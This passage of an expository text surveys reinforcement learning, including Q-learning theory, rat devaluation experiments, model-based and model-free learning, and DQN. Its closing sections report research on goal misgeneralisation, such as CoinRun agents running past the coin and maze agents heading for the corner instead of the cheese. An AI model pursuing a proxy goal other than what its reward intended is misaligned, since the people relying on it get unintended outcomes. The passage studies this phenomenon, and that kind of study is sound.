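The theorem has several conditions. There must be a finite number of states and actions, and rewards must stay within fixed limits. What happens next may involve chance, but the probabilities must depend only on the present state and action. The learner must keep a separate entry for every pair of a state and an action, and must try every action in every state infinitely many times. Finally, the learning rates for each pair must satisfy

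$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the learning rate on the $i$-th try. The first sum ensures that the corrections can overcome any starting value, however wrong. The second makes them shrink fast enough for good and bad luck to average out. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both. The fixed rate of 0.5 in the example breaks the second condition. It does no harm there because nothing is random, but with variable rewards the entries would never stop fluctuating.

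The proof uses an imaginary card game. Watkins and Dayan write each experience (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) on a card and stack the cards in order, with the learner's starting values on a card at the bottom. To take an action, a player looks down from the top for a card with the same state and action, then tosses a coin whose chance of heads is the learning rate from that experience. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player looks further down. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting value, and the game ends. The Q-learner's table always contains the optimal values for this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and moves come to match those of the real world, so the values in the table must approach the real optimal values too.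 The game is in effect a model of the world built from experience, but it exists only in the proof, and the learner itself has only the table.

Endless trials are a heavy requirement, but Watkins and Dayan note that no method could guarantee the best policy in a world with chance if it required fewer. An action that has failed a thousand times might still have been unlucky. The theorem also gives no limit on how long learning will take, and it assumes that the world's rules don't change. The shrinking learning rates it requires make an experienced learner slow to adjust to a change. After 1,000 rewarded visits to M with rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a learner would need about 8,000 unrewarded visits before it valued going on from S less than stopping, even if it used M's entry to calculate the value of going on.

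Correct values also don't ensure good results while the learner is still exploring. In a standard computer example, the shortest path to a goal follows the edge of a cliff. The learner loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. A Q-learner that moves at random one time in ten learns the correct values for the path along the edge and takes it, but a random move sometimes sends it over the cliff. A related method that takes the random moves into account settles on a longer path away from the cliff and scores better.

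The theorem also depends on the separate entries. Most large problems have too many states to list, so a program has to estimate values for states it has never met. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a full table, so the theorem doesn't cover the programs that later combined Q-learning with neural networks to play video games. But in a full table, the entries for an unfamiliar state still have their starting values, even if the learner knows a very similar state well.

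### A reward at the end of a corridor

Trying every action again and again sounds like something that random choice will take care of. In a long corridor it takes care of it very slowly. Imagine 20 rooms in a row. In each the learner can go on to the next room or stop, which ends the run and pays nothing. Going on from the last room pays 10. All entries start at 0, so the learner has no reason to prefer either action and picks one at random. To reach the reward it must choose "go on" 20 times running, and the chance of this is

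$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

At one run per second, the first success would take about 12 days on average. With 30 rooms, it would take 34 years. The learner learns nothing from earlier runs, because the predicted and actual rewards are all 0, so every prediction error is zero and the table doesn't change.

The first success changes only the entry for the last room. The entry for the room before it rises only when the learner reaches the last room again, and so on back to the start. This takes about another million runs on average. Some methods avoid this second wait by updating the entries for every step of a successful run at once, but they still require the wait for the first success.

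A small reward near the start makes matters worse. Suppose that stopping in the first room pays 1, as it did at S. Going on is still better, worth 1.35 after discounting, but the learner soon finds the reward of 1 and comes to prefer stopping. If it picks at random one time in ten, it now leaves the first room on only one run in 20, and the first success becomes ten times rarer.

The learner can also explore without choosing at random. If every entry starts at 10 instead of 0, the entry for stopping in each room soon falls, and the learner keeps moving towards actions it has not yet tested. In this corridor it would reach the end in a few dozen runs. This method is harder to use when there are more states than anyone could visit. The trainer can instead reward steps along the way, as Epstein did with his pigeons, but then has to know roughly where the route goes.

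Simon and Newell's human solvers would have used what they knew to choose what to try. The corridor learner has no information about corridors to guide its choices. A person who guessed that the last room might be worth reaching could easily solve the problem by choosing "go on" in each of the twenty rooms.

### Changing the probabilities directly

MENACE did not estimate values. Its beads were a policy in physical form, and *From A/B to RL (3/3)*, a programming tutorial, describes drawing a bead as sampling an action from the current policy. Modern policy-gradient methods also adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The policy depends on adjustable numbers, written together as $\theta$, which may be a single number or the millions of connection strengths in a neural network. After a run, a simple version of the method changes them by this rule:

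$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make that action more likely. $G$ is the total discounted reward that followed the action, and $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average result. The rule makes an action more likely if it did better than the baseline and less likely if it did worse.

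At S, the learner needs only one number, $\theta$. Let the probability of going on be $1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, which is 50 per cent when $\theta$ is 0, and let $\alpha$ be 0.1. Going on brings a total of 9 and stopping brings 1. Without a baseline, a run that goes on raises the probability of going on to 61 per cent. A run that stops lowers it to 49 per cent, because stopping also brings a small reward. The learner improves on average, but a few early stops can push it the wrong way. With a baseline of 5, halfway between the two results, either action moves the learner in the right direction. A run that goes on is 4 better than the baseline and raises the probability of going on to 55 per cent. A run that stops is 4 worse, which makes stopping less likely and so also raises the probability of going on to 55 per cent.

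Michie also used a baseline. His computer version of MENACE played about a game a second, but it never became infallible when it learned against a random opponent. He thought the rewards were too strong and that the program had "jumped to premature conclusions". He then changed it to compare each result with the average of past games, so a draw counted as a success if the program had usually lost and as a failure if it had usually won.

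Policy gradients don't need a list of states or an estimate for every action, which makes them practical for large neural networks, including language models. The corridor is still difficult for them, because if no run reaches the reward, every total and the baseline are 0, and the policy doesn't change.

They don't help with the empty goal either. When the learner visits only M, it makes no choices at S, so the rule never adjusts the number that controls them. In a neural network the same connections affect many situations, so a worse result than expected at M might also change the choice at S. But the change could make going on from S either more or less likely, because the rule doesn't connect that choice with arriving at M.

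## Rats whose food has lost its value

The model-free learner in the last section kept heading for a goal that it had found empty. Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to test rats for the same weakness, usually by making their food unappealing. A rat first learns to press a lever for pellets. Later, with the lever out of reach, it eats some pellets and the experimenter makes it ill. When the rat can reach the lever again, it should press less if it was pressing to get pellets. If reward has only linked the movement to the sight of the lever, the rat should press as much as before.

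In this research, an action counts as goal-directed if it depends both on knowing what it brings about and on currently wanting that outcome. Philosophers often require more. Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making*, express the idea as a small computer program in which the rat's readiness to press is *g* × *δ*, where *g* is how reliably the rat believes pressing will bring pellets and *δ* is how much it wants them. Spoiling the food reduces *δ* but not *g*, so readiness to press falls at once. A habit depends on neither quantity, so a change in how much the rat wants the food doesn't affect it.

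### Spoiled pellets

Adams first tried this in Anthony Dickinson's laboratory in 1980 and found only habit. His rats pressed just as fast whether or not they still liked the pellets. The result surprised the researchers there, because Tolman and Gleitman had shown in 1949 that rats can change their behavior when a goal loses its value. Their rats had learned to find two goal boxes in an E-shaped maze. After receiving shocks in one of the boxes, the rats immediately became reluctant to take the turn that led there.

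Adams and Dickinson suspected that their reward schedule had affected the results. In 1980 they had used an interval schedule, in which a press produces a pellet only after some time has passed since the last one, so pressing twice as fast produces hardly any more pellets. On a ratio schedule, each press has a certain chance of producing a pellet, so pressing twice as fast produces about twice as many.

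In the 1981 experiment, which used a ratio schedule, rats pressed a lever less after the food it produced had lost its value. Hungry rats first received two kinds of food in the same box, one for pressing the lever and the other regardless of what they did. Then, with no lever available, the experimenters injected some rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, after the earned food, and others after the free food. Over several pairings the rats came to eat less of the food that preceded the illness. In the final test the lever was back, but pressing it produced nothing. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less often than rats with an aversion to the free food.

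The second food makes it hard to attribute this result to illness or to a dislike of something eaten in the box, because both groups had been ill equally often and both had come to dislike a food they used to eat there. They differed only in whether pressing had produced that food. The rats must have learned which food pressing produced, and no store of action values contains this information.

The test must withhold food, because if each press delivered a spoiled pellet, the pellet would punish the press, and even a rat acting purely from habit would soon slow down. This happened in a later study, *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*. Rats given amphetamine before training kept pressing for a spoiled food as long as none arrived. Once the food did arrive, those given no further drug pressed less. Without food, a drop in pressing at the start of the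 test can come only from combining two things the rat learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad. The test has to be short, however, because the rat is also learning that the lever no longer delivers food.

The rats with the spoiled food pressed the lever less, but they didn't stop. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a lecture for philosophy students, asks why. If the pressing was a habit, spoiling the food should have had no effect, and if it was goal-directed, the rats should have given up. Dickinson answered that both processes had been causing the pressing all along, and that the remaining presses were probably habitual. On this view, "goal-directed" and "habitual" describe the causes of an action, and a single press can have both.

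Letting an animal fill up on a food lowers that food's value, as illness does. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before one test, they could drink their fill of that flavour for 45 minutes. On another day, they filled up on a different flavour. After limited training, they pressed less on the day they had filled up on the flavour they had worked for. The test compared each mouse with itself and measured the effect of a temporary change in appetite.

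### What a rat knows about its own dislikes

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food may not yet know that it dislikes the food. In several experiments, Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after they drank sugar water, and found that the rats pressed less only if they had tasted it again before the test. Apparently they had to discover that it now disgusted them. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats didn't need a second taste. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After a single illness following one of the foods, they did less of whichever action had earned it.

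Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, thought that the distance between the action and the food might explain the difference. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and finally rewarded the sequence with sugar water. Half the rats had an injection of lithium chloride straight afterwards. The others had it six hours later, too late to blame the sugar. During the sugar session the two groups had worked at about the same rate:

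| Group | First action, per minute | Second action, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Injection at once | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Injection after six hours | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The next day, in a test without sugar, the rats that had been injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, every rat became ill, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. The extra taste reduced the first action and left the second unchanged.

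These results make the test harder to interpret in two ways. Someone who measured only the first action would have concluded that the rats were acting from habit, although they needed only one more taste of the food to change their behaviour. Balleine and colleagues attribute the quick drop in the second action to a simpler process, in which expecting food nearby directly invigorates whatever the rat does beside it, so that drop need not mean that the rat has reasoned from the action to its result. The strongest evidence for such reasoning comes from designs like the one with two foods, and from actions some way from the food tray, in animals that have had a chance to find out what they now dislike.

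### Too much practice

Adams reported in 1982 that practice can remove this sensitivity to the food's value. He rewarded some rats for 100 lever presses and others for 500 before giving them an aversion to the pellets. In the test, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less than a comparison group whose food was still good. The rats with 500 pressed as much as their own comparison group, even though they had an aversion to the pellets.

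The law of effect explains the second group well. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* points out that it can't explain the first, so it is no longer a complete theory of how animals learn from reward. Thorndike's cats had at most a few dozen trials in a box. If they resembled Adams's rats, they may well have known that the loop led to fish, but nobody tested this by devaluing the fish.

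Dickinson argued in 1985 that practice produces habits because the rat's pressing becomes steady, not because of the number of presses. Early in training, a rat sometimes presses a lot and sometimes very little, and it gets more food when it presses more. Later it presses steadily, so it no longer experiences what happens when it stops, and its knowledge that pressing causes food fades. By this account, an interval schedule, where pressing faster earns little extra food, should produce habits even after short training. Ratio-trained rats are indeed more sensitive to devaluation than interval-trained rats. This difference also accounts for Adams's failure in 1980.

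A study of young children by Klossek and colleagues (2011) fits the same explanation. Some children could always choose between two actions, each of which played a different video clip. Others had only one action available at a time, but performed each as often as the first group did. The experimenters showed the children one of the clips until they were bored with it, then made both actions available to all of them. The children who had always had a choice chose the action that played the other clip. The rest, who had never passed up one clip to get the other, chose both actions equally often.

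Evidence from the brain supports treating habit and goal-directed action as two separate processes. As a habit develops, control passes from the inner part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, to its outer part. Damage to the inner part makes lightly trained rats insensitive to devaluation, while damage to the outer part keeps heavily trained rats sensitive to it. The second result would be hard to explain if habit were just a weak form of goal-directed action.

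### A maze learned without food

Devaluation shows that rats know what an action brings. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik showed in 1930 that rats also learn where paths lead when there is no food at the end. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions, each with one correct turn and one dead end. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer errors. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food for the first ten days, then found it every day from day 11. On day 12, those rats made about as few errors as the rats that had been fed from the start.

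Psychologists call this latent learning, because what the rats had learned did not show until they had a use for it. A table of Q-values would not have produced such a sudden improvement, because one meal changes only the entry for the last junction. Methods that update every choice of a run at once would have reinforced the wrong turns the rats took on day 11 along with the right ones. A rat that already knew where each turn led could find food once and use that knowledge the next day.

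The usual objection is that the unfed rats may still have been rewarded. The experimenters lifted them out at the end of the maze, which a rat may like, and they improved somewhat even without food. Perhaps they had formed weak habits of taking the right turns, and the food then gave them a reason to hurry. Clark Hull, the leading habit theorist of the period, came to accept that the size of an expected reward can energise existing habits. That account can explain much of the maze result. It is much weaker at explaining the behaviour of the rats that had eaten two foods in one box, since a general loss of energy would have affected both groups alike.

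### Two systems and a way to choose between them

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain contains both a model-free and a model-based learner. Their estimates sometimes differ, as they do for a lever whose pellets have lost their value. On this theory, the brain tracks how uncertain each estimate is and acts on the more certain one.

The balance shifts with practice because the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. Stored values begin as guesses, and each correction relies on other guesses, so they are unreliable early on and improve with experience. A model makes better use of a few observations, but searching through possible consequences takes so much work that the brain has to take shortcuts, and the resulting errors do not shrink with practice. Suppose the calculated value of a press is typically wrong by 2 units, while the stored value is wrong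 by 5 after 100 presses and by 1 after 500. The brain should then calculate at first and rely on the stored value later. As a result, the rat slows down if its food is spoiled after 100 presses but carries on if it is spoiled after 500.

The theory also predicts that actions close to the food will stay goal-directed longest, because working out their consequences takes only a step or two. The rats in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* visited the food tray less after devaluation, even though they pressed the lever as much as before. But Balleine and colleagues would explain this by the direct pull of nearby food, so the finding doesn't clearly favour either side.

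According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, researchers have treated the ability to reproduce Adams's result as a key test of such theories. The test is not very demanding, since quite different theories pass it. In Dickinson and Pérez's theory, the habitual and goal-directed processes add their effects together instead of competing for control. The goal-directed part depends on the correlation between how fast the animal works and how fast food arrives. This explains the leftover presses and the difference between schedules more directly than uncertainty does. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) propose that actions and habits cooperate. In their view, a habit is a practised sequence that a goal-directed decision can start as a unit, as when someone decides to make coffee and then goes through the movements without deciding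 on each.

### Two spaceships

Rats must train for weeks before an experimenter can devalue the food, and each rat provides only one clean test. In 2011, Daw and colleagues published a task for people, now known as the two-step task, that provides a small test on nearly every trial. In a version made for children, the player picks one of two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet on 70 per cent of trips and to the purple planet on 30 per cent, and ship B does the reverse. On each planet the player then picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly, so there is always something to learn.

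The revealing trips are the unusual ones. Suppose a player takes ship A, lands on the purple planet and gets treasure there. For a model-free learner, choosing A has just paid off, so it becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner raises its opinion of the purple planet and then works out how to get back. If it expects 0.7 pieces of treasure on the purple planet and 0.4 on the red, the two ships are worth

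$$A: 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.49 \qquad B: 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.61$$

so it switches to B, the ship it didn't take. The two learners lean in these directions on the next trip:

| Last trip | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Same ship | Same ship |
| Unusual planet, treasure | Same ship | Other ship |
| Usual planet, nothing | Other ship | Other ship |
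| Unusual planet, nothing | Other ship | Same ship |

People were more likely to repeat a choice that had led to treasure, as a model-free learner would be, but this effect was weaker after an unusual trip. Daw and colleagues concluded that people mix both methods, and many later studies used the task to measure how much a person uses each.

That measurement assumes that the player has the right model of the game, an assumption Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged in 2020. A player might think, wrongly, that ships change their routes for several trips at a time. After ship A has made an unusual flight to a planet with treasure, this player chooses A again because they expect it to return there. The choice looks model-free, but the player planned it using a mistaken model. When Feher da Silva and Hare gave people fuller instructions, with a story that explained the unusual trips,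 their choices became almost entirely model-based. Much of the apparent mixture of model-free and model-based choices in earlier studies may have come from players misunderstanding the game.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and take a simple learned rule for model-based reasoning. Thomas Akam and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a learner could acquire a rule such as "if the last treasure came from the purple planet, take ship B" through reward alone, and so produce the model-based pattern without working anything out. Heavily trained animals have plenty of time to pick up such a rule.

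A study by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) supports part of the original conclusion. They had people play a variant of the game without explaining its structure. At first, reward strengthened the choices that came before it, and only a minority became model-based with experience. Once the experimenters explained how the game worked, most people quickly became much more model-based. People can evidently learn in the model-free way, at least when they have no model to use, but how much they do so in the standard task depends heavily on what the experimenter tells them.

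### Habits that people refuse to form

Evidence that extended practice turns people's actions into habits is mixed. An influential brain-imaging study by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009 found that people who had practised pressing buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of practice did not. In 2018, however, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments with different tasks, and extended practice did not make people insensitive to an outcome's loss of value in any of them. A later study across several laboratories also found no general effect of longer training. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, which overstates the human evidence.

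Changing the test hasn't helped much. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes a test that kept the reward as attractive as before but changed what responding achieved. In training, people had a 60 per cent chance of a reward if they responded and none if they didn't. In the test, doing nothing brought a reward 90 per cent of the time, so they did better to stop responding. By the third day, they had practised with one cue for 23 two-minute blocks and with another for five, but the extra practice produced no detectable habit. However, people see the new outcomes during this test, so a habit could adjust within a block, just as rats slow down when spoiled food arrives.

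Defenders of the theory reply that people do form habits but override them. Someone who has just eaten a bag of crisps and then sees a button for crisps can easily guess what the experimenter is after. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested whether people were overriding habits. People practised pressing a particular key for each symbol over several days, and then some of the keys were switched. They pressed the new keys when they had time. But those with long practice often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within a few tenths of a second, so they had formed a habit that they could override with a little more time.

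Habits also show up when people aren't on their guard. Butterfill (2022), in *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*, cites a cinema study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more stale popcorn than others did, even though they disliked it. The study can't show that reward training produced the habit, since nobody recorded it forming. Overall, the human results support the existence of habits much better than they support a simple rule that enough practice makes an action habitual.

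### Dopamine

People sometimes take the discovery that dopamine neurons respond to prediction errors as evidence that animals are model-free learners. There is good evidence that these signals drive learning. In an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues (2013), rats already knew that a sound meant sugar. When a light came on with the sound, they would normally have learned little about the light, because the sugar was no surprise. The experimenters activated the dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, and the rats then learned that the light meant sugar too.

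Researchers still disagreed in 2025 and 2026 about exactly what the signal represents. Jeong and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to its likely causes, instead of correcting a prediction. Qian and colleagues (2025) compared the two ideas in mice by adding extra rewards between trials. The extra rewards weakened the dopamine response to the original cue when they came unannounced, but not when they had a cue of their own. A prediction-error model predicts this difference if it also represents the waiting time between trials, while the looking-back theory does not. But in 2026, Burke and colleagues published evidence that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, so that with ten times the gap they need only about a tenth as many rewards. The standard update rule doesn't predict this, because its learning rate is fixed.

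Different parts of the striatum may also receive different signals. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in the tail of a mouse's striatum tracked how unexpected an action was in its situation, regardless of the reward it earned. Such a signal would strengthen whatever the animal usually does. If so, some habits may grow from repetition rather than directly from reward, which would mean revising the law of effect in the area where it has held up best. Prediction errors remain the leading explanation for much of the dopamine data, but a single error signal broadcast to the whole brain no longer seems adequate.

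None of this shows whether an action is habitual or goal-directed, because a learner with a model also needs prediction errors to notice when an action leads somewhere unexpected. Sharpe and colleagues (2017) found that dopamine signals helped rats learn that one neutral event follows another, even without a reward, which is the kind of knowledge a model consists of.

### What the lever can show

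*Stimulus control of habits* describes rats whose behaviour looked purposeful. They had two levers, and a signal showed which one would currently deliver food pellets. The rats reliably pressed the correct lever and switched when the signal changed. The experimenters then gave some of them an aversion to the pellets. In a test without food, these rats chose the correct lever as often as rats that still liked the pellets, so their choices followed the signal but took no account of their aversion. When the pellets returned, they pressed less than the others.

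During training, the lightly trained rats of 1981 would have looked no more intelligent than these. Only some of the behaviour that animals learn from reward is goal-directed, and how well or smoothly an animal performs doesn't show whether its behaviour is. A rat that passes the devaluation test has shown only that it knows what pressing brings and whether it still wants that outcome. It might have looked only one step ahead. The test doesn't show whether the rat compared different courses of action, or whether it could have worked out how to get food from an apparatus it had never seen.

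## Game-playing agents when the game is changed

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. They called it a deep Q-network, or DQN. Stronger programs have since replaced it, but Atari games are still a convenient place to test what a trained program, or agent, has learned. A researcher can change one thing in a game after training and see what the agent does, much as Adams and Dickinson spoiled a rat's food and then gave it back the lever to see whether it would still press it.

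### From a table to a network

DQN used Q-learning, but no table could hold an entry for every picture a game can show. The program received the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 points in 256 shades of grey, and the number of possible screens of that kind has about 17,000 digits. Mnih and colleagues therefore replaced the table with a neural network, which took in the four screens and produced a number for each joystick action in place of a table entry. Each game had between four and 18 actions, and the program usually took the one with the highest number.

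Learning meant adjusting the network's connection strengths, $\theta$, to make the square of the prediction error smaller:

$$L(\theta) = \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

The symbols are those of the Q-learning rule, except that $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the connection strengths, which the program refreshed only once every 10,000 updates. A network has no separate entry for each screen, so correcting the estimate for one screen changes the estimates for many others. This helps the program respond sensibly to screens it has never seen, but a correction can also shift the target that the estimate is being moved towards. The program computed the target from the older copy so that the target stayed fixed between refreshes. It also stored its most recent million experiences and learned from random samples of them. According to Google Research's *From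 Pixels to Actions*, its performance deteriorated severely without this replay.

Mnih and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the network on each of 49 games, for the equivalent of about 38 days of play per game. They compared its scores with those of a professional games tester, who had practised each game for about two hours, on this scale:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

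In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Random play averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the tester is 100, DQN scored 1,327 per cent. It scored more than 75 per cent in 29 of the 49 games and beat earlier reinforcement learning programs in 43. After enough practice at Breakout, DQN dug a tunnel through one side of the wall and sent the ball up behind the bricks, where it bounced around and cleared them. A program that had merely learned high values for screens with a half-dug tunnel would play the same way, so the tactic doesn't prove that DQN was planning, even though it looks like a plan.

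DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,367. The player has to climb down a ladder, swing across on a rope, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key before earning any points. DQN explored by choosing actions at random, so this was the same problem as the long corridor. Later programs used better exploration methods, and by 2020 they had beaten the human benchmark in all the standard Atari games.

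### Easier games and lower scores

A high score in the original game is little evidence of how the agent achieves it. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a newer kind of agent on Breakout, then raised the paddle by a few pixels or put an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen, and the agent's scores fell sharply. Shani Gamrian and Yoav Goldberg found that small visual changes to the background made a trained Breakout agent fail completely. Training it further on the altered game took longer than training a new network from scratch.

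Such results might simply reflect a harder game, since a wall in the middle could make Breakout harder for anyone. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore made games easier. The games' original code is not public, so they altered values in each game's memory while it ran. They call their collection of more than 200 variations HackAtari. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still. In a variation of Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts disappear. A variation of Space Invaders moves the player's shields sideways by one to three pixels, which people often fail to notice.

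Each agent had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at normal speed. Blüml and colleagues then tested the agents on variations of 17 games, and every type of agent did significantly worse overall. For 15 of the games, they also recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. People scored much better on the variation in 11 games and somewhat better in two. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that never stop chasing the player, and clearly worse in Ms Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from raw pixels, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

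The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between agents and people. Blüml and colleagues chose those 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and they expected people not to. People always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. People also already knew what roads and cars are and could keep learning during the test, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed. Across the larger set of variations, IMPALA's average score was still higher than a human expert's. None of this explains why an agent that can cross a busy road has trouble crossing one full of parked cars.

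Pong provides a likely explanation. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so it is usually at about the same height as the ball. Earlier work had shown that trained agents use the opponent's position to decide where to put their own paddle. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still after each return, they removed a clue that a person watching the ball would not need. Researchers could easily have overlooked the agents' reliance on this clue, because maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a good player.

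Some of the agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, and colour changes hardly affected them. The best of these agents, which used decision trees, lost less than 30 per cent of their scores in nine of the 15 games. Most changes to how a game works still caused large losses, so difficulty in recognising objects from pixels explains only part of the problem.

### Past the coin

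The Pong agent earned the same points by following the opponent as it would have by following the ball. The game CoinRun shows what can happen when two different goals earn the same reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. The player starts at the far left of each automatically generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a single coin at the far right, which is the only reward.

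Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. They still avoided the enemies and obstacles, whereas agents whose skills had failed would have got stuck or died. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills when its circumstances change but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

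Counting the coins collected can hide the problem, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent might have collected more only because it was better at staying alive. It too kept going right after missing the coin.

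Reward could not have taught the agent which goal to pursue. In training, the coin lay against the wall at the end of every level. Suppose the researchers had wanted an agent that runs to the end, and had given 10 points for that instead of for the coin. For every training run $\tau$, the total reward would have been the same:

$$G_{\text{coin}}(\tau) = G_{\text{end}}(\tau)$$

The learning rule uses only the screens, the actions and the rewards, so it would have made the same changes to the network. More training on the same levels would not have helped, because the two totals would have kept matching. The agent learned whichever rule was easier for that network to acquire, and "go right" doesn't require recognising a coin.

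A few exceptions in training can separate the goal of getting the coin from that of running right. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, and more exceptions improved them further. The agents had little incentive to change. If an agent that always runs right picks up the coin in passing in 55 per cent of the altered levels, it misses the reward in only 0.9 per cent of all levels. But training lasted 200 million steps and a level lasts at most 1,000, so the agent would have missed the coin at least 1,800 times. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to fetch the coin from anywhere in a level after training with it anywhere in the last fifth.

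The same remedy was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. These agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led them to the cheese.

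"Go right" describes the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but the agent may not contain a single goal that matches it. The agents learned by a policy-gradient method in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates values to guide the learning. The value estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent that followed its value estimates would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 tests where the agent reached it, the agent ran through and kept going right. The part that estimates values had therefore learned to substitute the wall for the coin, while the part that chooses actions had learned to go right.

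An agent can also come to treat a means as an end. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent has to collect keys to open chests and earns points only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and the agent had no need to represent what keys were for. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests. Before opening the last chest, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

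These agents resemble Adams's overtrained rats, which kept pressing for pellets they no longer liked, but the CoinRun agent had less information to go on. The rats had eaten the pellets and been ill, while nothing in the agent's experience indicated that the coin mattered more than the wall. A person would probably guess correctly, but only because people who play video games know that coins are usually worth having.

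### What a maze-solving network was aiming for

In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside one of the maze networks, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent, a mouse, had trained with cheese placed somewhere in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetched it and sometimes went to the corner. It was more likely to turn off towards the cheese when the path to it was short, and also when it was close in a straight line. Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an agent that compares routes, because the mouse can't walk through walls.

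Part of the network's internal activity consists of grids of numbers, called channels, whose layout corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that were active around the cheese. They then changed the numbers by hand, without moving the cheese or retraining the network. Raising a single number in one of these channels often made the mouse head for the corresponding place in the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked better for some places than for others, and the mouse was still drawn to the corner.

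The network represented where the cheese was, and this representation helped steer the mouse. Researchers could alter it to redirect the mouse, so the behaviour came from more than a list of which way to turn at each junction. But the network had several influences on its actions, and which one prevailed depended on the maze. Langosco and colleagues described their first maze agent simply as going to the corner instead of the cheese, which doesn't fit this one. Being able to redirect the mouse also doesn't show that the network plans, since something much simpler, such as a tendency to turn towards wherever those channels are active, might account for much of the effect.

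### Learning after training has stopped

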